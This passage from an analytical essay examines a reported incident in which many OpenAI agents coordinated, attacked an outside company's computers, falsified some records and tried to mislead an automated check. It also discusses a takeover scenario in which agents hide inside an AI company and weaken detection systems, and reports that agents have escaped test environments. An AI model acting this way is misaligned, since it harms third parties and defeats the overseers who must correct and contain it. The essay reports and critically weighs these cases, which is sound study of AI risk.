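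The agents in the incident showed considerable capability, but more as a group than as individuals. They divided up the work and together reached results that Wijk and colleagues think none could have reached alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents whose records the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The incident fits Karnofsky's emphasis on numbers better than Bostrom's idea of a single superior mind.

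It also bears on Grace's doubts about motive. A small, short-term goal was enough to lead hundreds of the agents to attack an outside company. But Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to gain lasting control of anything, and Grace would expect none from agents with such a goal.

People had supplied nearly everything the agents used. OpenAI had trained them, given them computers, started thousands at once, connected them to a shared service and assigned them hacking tasks. Activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July. The agents were therefore like a clerk who misuses an employer's equipment, and would have had much less power on their own.

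The harm fell far short of a catastrophe. The agents attacked a company's computers, and nobody has reported any deaths. The same skills could do more damage if someone directed them at a hospital or a power grid, but the incident does not show how much.

The investigation has weaknesses. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they analysed it with AI systems that often made mistakes. About 7 percent of the records they examined contained small falsifications by the agents. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

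### How far along the road

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in her own name. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks a takeover would begin inside an AI company, where agents would keep a hidden operation running, draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would meanwhile hand over more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled the development of their successors. If governments and armies depended on AI by then, the agents could seize control of armed force. Cotra expects the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

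Her evidence supports the early part of this account much better than the end. The agents cooperated on a large scale and tried to mislead an automated check, and she thinks they could have hidden from people more carefully if that had been their aim. But the later steps require people to keep giving computers and work to systems they have reason to distrust, and to keep connecting weapons to them. Being halfway through the steps is also a poor measure of progress, because the remaining ones may be much harder. One reader of her essay questioned whether "rogue agency" is the right description, since the agents may just have been trying too hard to complete their tasks. The distinction matters for how to prevent a repetition, though it doesn't change the harm to the company they attacked.

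The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described incidents similar to those involving OpenAI's agents, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

We cannot work out how often agents overstep their instructions from a count of incidents unless we also know how many tasks they ran, and the count does not measure how dangerous the incidents were. People choose the tasks, tools and permissions in a test, and an agent that oversteps there is still far from killing anyone. The incidents do weaken the assumption that owners can reliably confine their agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

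### What a thousand copies count as

Human catastrophes have usually needed many people who could, at least in principle, have chosen differently. Copies of a single model may not be independent in this way. By Kelly's reasoning, if each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping a plot secret, a plot of twenty people might have only a 36 percent chance of staying secret. Twenty copies that always made the same choice would behave like one plotter, so the chance would rise to 95 percent. This similarity could also protect us, since every copy of a model that reliably refused to join would refuse.

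Real copies fall between these extremes, because they receive different tasks and see different information. Most of the agents in OpenAI's test never joined the message board, and about 500 of those that joined took no part in the attack. The test also used several models. The agents had a coordinator, a division of labour and rules for working together, so they looked more like a group than like one individual acting in many places.

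In an undated draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt gives a reason to think of AI as something closer to a natural force. He finds 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He traces such disasters to large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and coordinated groups of people. AI systems can also copy themselves, and they might be able to coordinate. The comparison suggests where to look for danger but is weak evidence of how much there is, since computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without killing people on that scale.

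In "AI as Social Technology," an essay in the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* collection, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a model is less like a new person than a new way of organising what people already know and do. They doubt that even artificial general intelligence would produce a bureaucracy that no longer needed people.

Events in July would probably have gone much the same without the agent that started the main message board, because another agent had set up a different board five hours earlier. The coordinator may have mattered more, but it had the same task as the agent that started the board, and hundreds of other agents were available to take over its work. Individual copies seem to have been about as replaceable as the policemen at Józefów.

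Changing the model might have made more difference, since a decision in training affects every copy. In that sense a model can be a decisive individual even if no single copy is. But other companies' agents have also cheated and escaped their limits, so a different model might have behaved similarly. The causes would then lie mainly in how the industry trains and tests its agents, and withdrawing one model would not remove them.
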